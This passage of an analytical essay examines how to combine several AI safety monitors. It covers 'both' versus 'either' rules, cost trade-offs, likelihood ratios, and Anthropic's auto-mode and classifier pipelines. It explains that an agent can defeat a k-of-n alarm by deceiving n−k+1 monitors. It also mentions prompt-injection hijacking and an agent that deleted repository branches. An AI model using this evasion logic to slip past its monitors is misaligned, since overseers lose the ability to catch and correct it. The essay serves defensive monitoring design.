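If an alarm requires flags from k of n monitors, an agent can prevent it by deceiving n − k + 1 of them. The table shows how many of 100 harmful cases each rule catches, assuming independent monitors that each catch 80% of them.

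| Rule | Agent deceives no monitor | Agent always deceives one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 64 | 0 |
| Either of two | 96 | 80 |
| All three | 51 | 0 |
| Two of three | 90 | 64 |
| Any of three | 99 | 96 |

Staged tests can easily overlook this weakness. If the agent in the staged cases is not trying to evade the monitors, the test measures the first column, but the second may describe the company's actual situation.

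The problem is worst for monitors that detect different things, which are otherwise the most attractive to pair because they are less likely to share mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of one monitor that checks an agent's actions and another that checks its reasoning. The first can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning but does something forbidden, and the second can catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent. Anthropic calls the two complementary, which is true if either can raise an alarm. If both must flag the case, the pair misses both kinds of agent.

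How much this matters depends on the agent. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it had not seen models pursue goals of their own in practice. The incidents in its log came from overeager agents, such as one that deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. An overeager agent has no reason to hide, so ordinary detection rates should apply to it fairly well. But an outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page, and that person has good reason to test which attacks the monitors miss.

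### When to require agreement

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Requiring agreement lowers the false alarm rate from F₁ to F₂ and the detection rate from D₁ to D₂. If the base rate is B, the change saves money when:

(1 − B)(F₁ − F₂) × C_F > B(D₁ − D₂) × C_M

Dividing both sides by B(D₁ − D₂) × C_F gives:

C_M / C_F < (1 − B)(F₁ − F₂) / [B(D₁ − D₂)]

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms avoided per extra miss. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful, it is 619.

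The table gives the total cost of false alarms and misses for independent monitors in two hypothetical scenarios. In both, reading a flagged transcript costs $10. In the first, the harm is easy to repair and a miss costs $2,000, perhaps because an engineer has to redo two days of work. In the second, a miss costs $1 million because the agent has destroyed data that nobody can recover.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, repairable harm | Total cost, irreversible harm |
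|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9,999 | 20 | $140,000 | $20.1 million |
| Both of two | 100 | 36 | $73,000 | $36.0 million |
| Either of two | 19,900 | 4 | $207,000 | $4.2 million |
| Two of three | 300 | 10.4 | $24,000 | $10.4 million |
| Any of three | 29,700 | 0.8 | $299,000 | $1.1 million |

With two monitors, requiring both to agree costs least when the harm is repairable, and accepting a flag from either costs least when the harm is irreversible. The cheaper rule switches from the first to the second when a miss costs about $6,200, or 619 times the cost of a review.

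A single monitor is never the best choice here. Going from "both" to one monitor adds about 9,900 false alarms and catches 16 more harmful cases, and going from one monitor to "either" does the same again, so if the first change is worth making, the second is too. This holds for any two equally accurate monitors, even if their errors are correlated, although correlation can move the point at which "either" becomes preferable to "both". This comparison ignores the cost of running the second monitor.

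With three monitors, the two-of-three rule is the cheapest in the table when a miss costs between about $80 and $31,000. This range depends on all three monitors being independent.

The base rate matters just as much. If each review costs $10 and the base rate for severe monitor evasion is 1.9%, the preferred rule changes when a miss costs just $32.

In the irreversible case, the alarm must also come before the action, because reading a transcript the next day will not restore the data. The company has to hold the action while someone or something checks it, so a false alarm causes a delay as well as a review.

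### False alarms that make reviewers careless

The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but many false alarms can also make people miss real problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. In auto mode, an AI classifier makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one, which would not actually run.

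The testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

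A similar decline among reviewers could reverse the comparison between rules. Suppose they recognise 5% of real cases when a single monitor sends them 10,079 alarms, but 17% when requiring two monitors to agree reduces that to 164. They would find 4 of the 80 harmful transcripts that the single monitor flagged, and 11 of the 64 that both monitors flagged. Professional reviewers should do much better, but the same reasoning applies. If extra false alarms cut the share of real cases that reviewers recognise by more than a fifth, requiring agreement finds more misbehaviour.

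The experiment also shows that requiring two checks to agree can leave most commands unblocked when one check is weak. Of the 1,053 commands, 137 (13%) were blocked by both the testers and auto mode, and 943 (90%) were blocked by at least one of them. The testers alone blocked only six of those 943.

### Combining scores with a likelihood ratio

A company does not have to choose between "both" and "either". It can give each transcript a likelihood ratio, much as GstLAL does for its triggers. If the two monitors return scores s₁ and s₂, the ratio is:

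Λ = P(s₁, s₂ | harmful) / P(s₁, s₂ | benign)

The company raises an alarm when Λ is above a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, proves that no other rule based on the same scores catches more harmful cases at the same false alarm rate. If an alarm always prevents the harm, the threshold that minimises the total cost is:

t = [(1 − B) / B] × (C_F / C_M)

In the example, each monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 1% of benign ones. A flag therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by 0.8/0.01, or 80, and a verdict of "benign" multiplies it by 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2. If the monitors are independent, Λ is 6,400 when both flag the transcript, about 16 when only one does, and about 0.04 when neither does.

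The threshold is 50 when the harm is repairable, so both monitors must flag, and 0.1 when it is irreversible, so one flag is enough. Requiring both flags and accepting either one are therefore the same rule with different thresholds.

The likelihood ratio is more useful when the monitors differ. Suppose a new monitor catches only 50% of harmful transcripts but flags just 0.01% of benign ones. Its flag multiplies the ratio by 5,000, so Λ is about 1,000 even if the other monitor does not flag the transcript, well above the threshold of 50. A flag from the other monitor alone gives a ratio of only 40. The best rule is then to raise an alarm whenever the new monitor flags a transcript and to ignore a lone flag from the other. A rule that only counts flags cannot do this, because it treats a lone flag the same whichever monitor raised it.

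The ratio can also account for an agent that evades one monitor. The factor of 0.2 is right only if a harmful case would probably have triggered the second monitor. If the agent can always deceive that monitor, its "benign" verdict is no longer evidence of innocence, and the factor rises from 0.2 to about 1. A flag from the first monitor then gives a ratio of about 81 instead of 16, which is enough for an alarm even when the harm is repairable.

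These calculations depend on good calibration data. Multiplying the two monitors' factors is correct only if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 on both benign and harmful transcripts, two flags give a combined factor of about 224. A company that assumed independence would use 6,400, nearly 30 times the correct value.

To avoid that mistake, the company has to estimate how often each combination of scores occurs. Two monitors with whole-number scores from 0 to 10 have 121 possible combinations, and 1,000 benign transcripts would include few or no examples of most of the suspicious ones. By chance, a score of 7 might even look more suspicious than a 9. The company can smooth the estimates, or require that a higher score never lowers the ratio. It will still have to extrapolate for the most extreme scores, as LIGO does with one detector.

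The harmful examples are less reliable than the benign ones because they come mostly from staged cases, and a new agent may misbehave differently. With little data, a simple count of flags could easily work better than a badly estimated ratio.

### LIGO's alerts and retractions

LIGO also avoids having to make one final decision. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA describe a series of responses that become more demanding as the evidence improves:

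1. Within about ten minutes of an event, computers send out preliminary alerts without human approval. An event qualifies if any search program estimates that noise would produce it less than twice a day.
2. Events that pass the much stricter threshold for significant alerts go to human experts, who check the data and the detectors. Less significant events get no further analysis.
3. Within 24 hours, the team either confirms a significant alert or retracts it.
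4. If a less significant event turns out to match something like a gamma-ray burst, the team can promote it to a significant alert.

The lower threshold lets through as many as ten false alarms a day from the merger searches. Between April 2024 and January 2025, LIGO and its partners published 1,820 candidates, including the 114 significant ones. The nine retractions among those seem to have been correct, because none of the nine passed even the lower threshold when analysts searched the final data. That search also found 23 probable signals that the fast searches had missed, though only three were strong.

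This works because nobody has to take drastic action on a preliminary alert. Astronomers can decide for themselves whether a weak candidate is worth telescope time, and a retraction limits how much of that time is wasted.

An AI company could similarly respond to one flag with a small, reversible step, such as pausing the agent or saving its records, and require stronger evidence before shutting down a project or accusing a user. In the million transcripts, two independent monitors would cause about 20,000 pauses, and both would flag 164 of the same transcripts. Of the transcripts flagged by only one monitor, 32 would be harmful, or about one in 620. That is too few to justify reading every transcript with a single flag when the harm is repairable, but the company could keep those transcripts and look again if new evidence appeared.

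Pausing is less useful when a single action does the harm. The check then has to come before the action, as it does in two systems Anthropic has built.

### Second checks in production

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They aim to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the version described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a cheap probe monitors every conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted sum:

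final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This is closer to a likelihood-ratio rule than to requiring both monitors to agree, because a very high probe score can outweigh some doubt from the classifier. But the classifier never runs on conversations that the probe doesn't flag, so it cannot correct the probe's misses.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% overall, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of the refusals in the trial would have been correct, so the false alarm rate was presumably a little below 0.05%. People hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that could extract detailed answers to all eight test questions.

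The two stages seem partly independent. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, this comparison used attacks, while the number of joint false alarms depends on how the stages score benign conversations. Both stages also learned from similar training data and judge the same conversation.

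Auto mode in Claude Code uses two stages as well. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the system:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
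| Staged data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and more than doubles the misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often actions are dangerous, which Anthropic does not report. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each additional miss. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In later tests with deliberately hostile examples, the AI safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

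False alarms in Claude Code's auto mode cause little disruption. A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

The second stage is not independent of the first, because both use the same model and input and differ only in the final instruction. The error rates also suggest dependence. The first stage flags 8.5% of benign actions, so if the stages were independent, the second would have to block 4.7% of benign actions when shown all of them to produce the joint false alarm rate of 0.4% (8.5% × 4.7%). That would be surprisingly high for the more careful stage. It would probably block far fewer, most of which the first stage also flags.

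Auto mode shows that a second check can remove most false alarms without being independent, as long as it is more accurate than the first. But a second check cannot supply missing information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A third check of the same messages would probably repeat the mistake, but a separate record of what the user had authorised could correct it.
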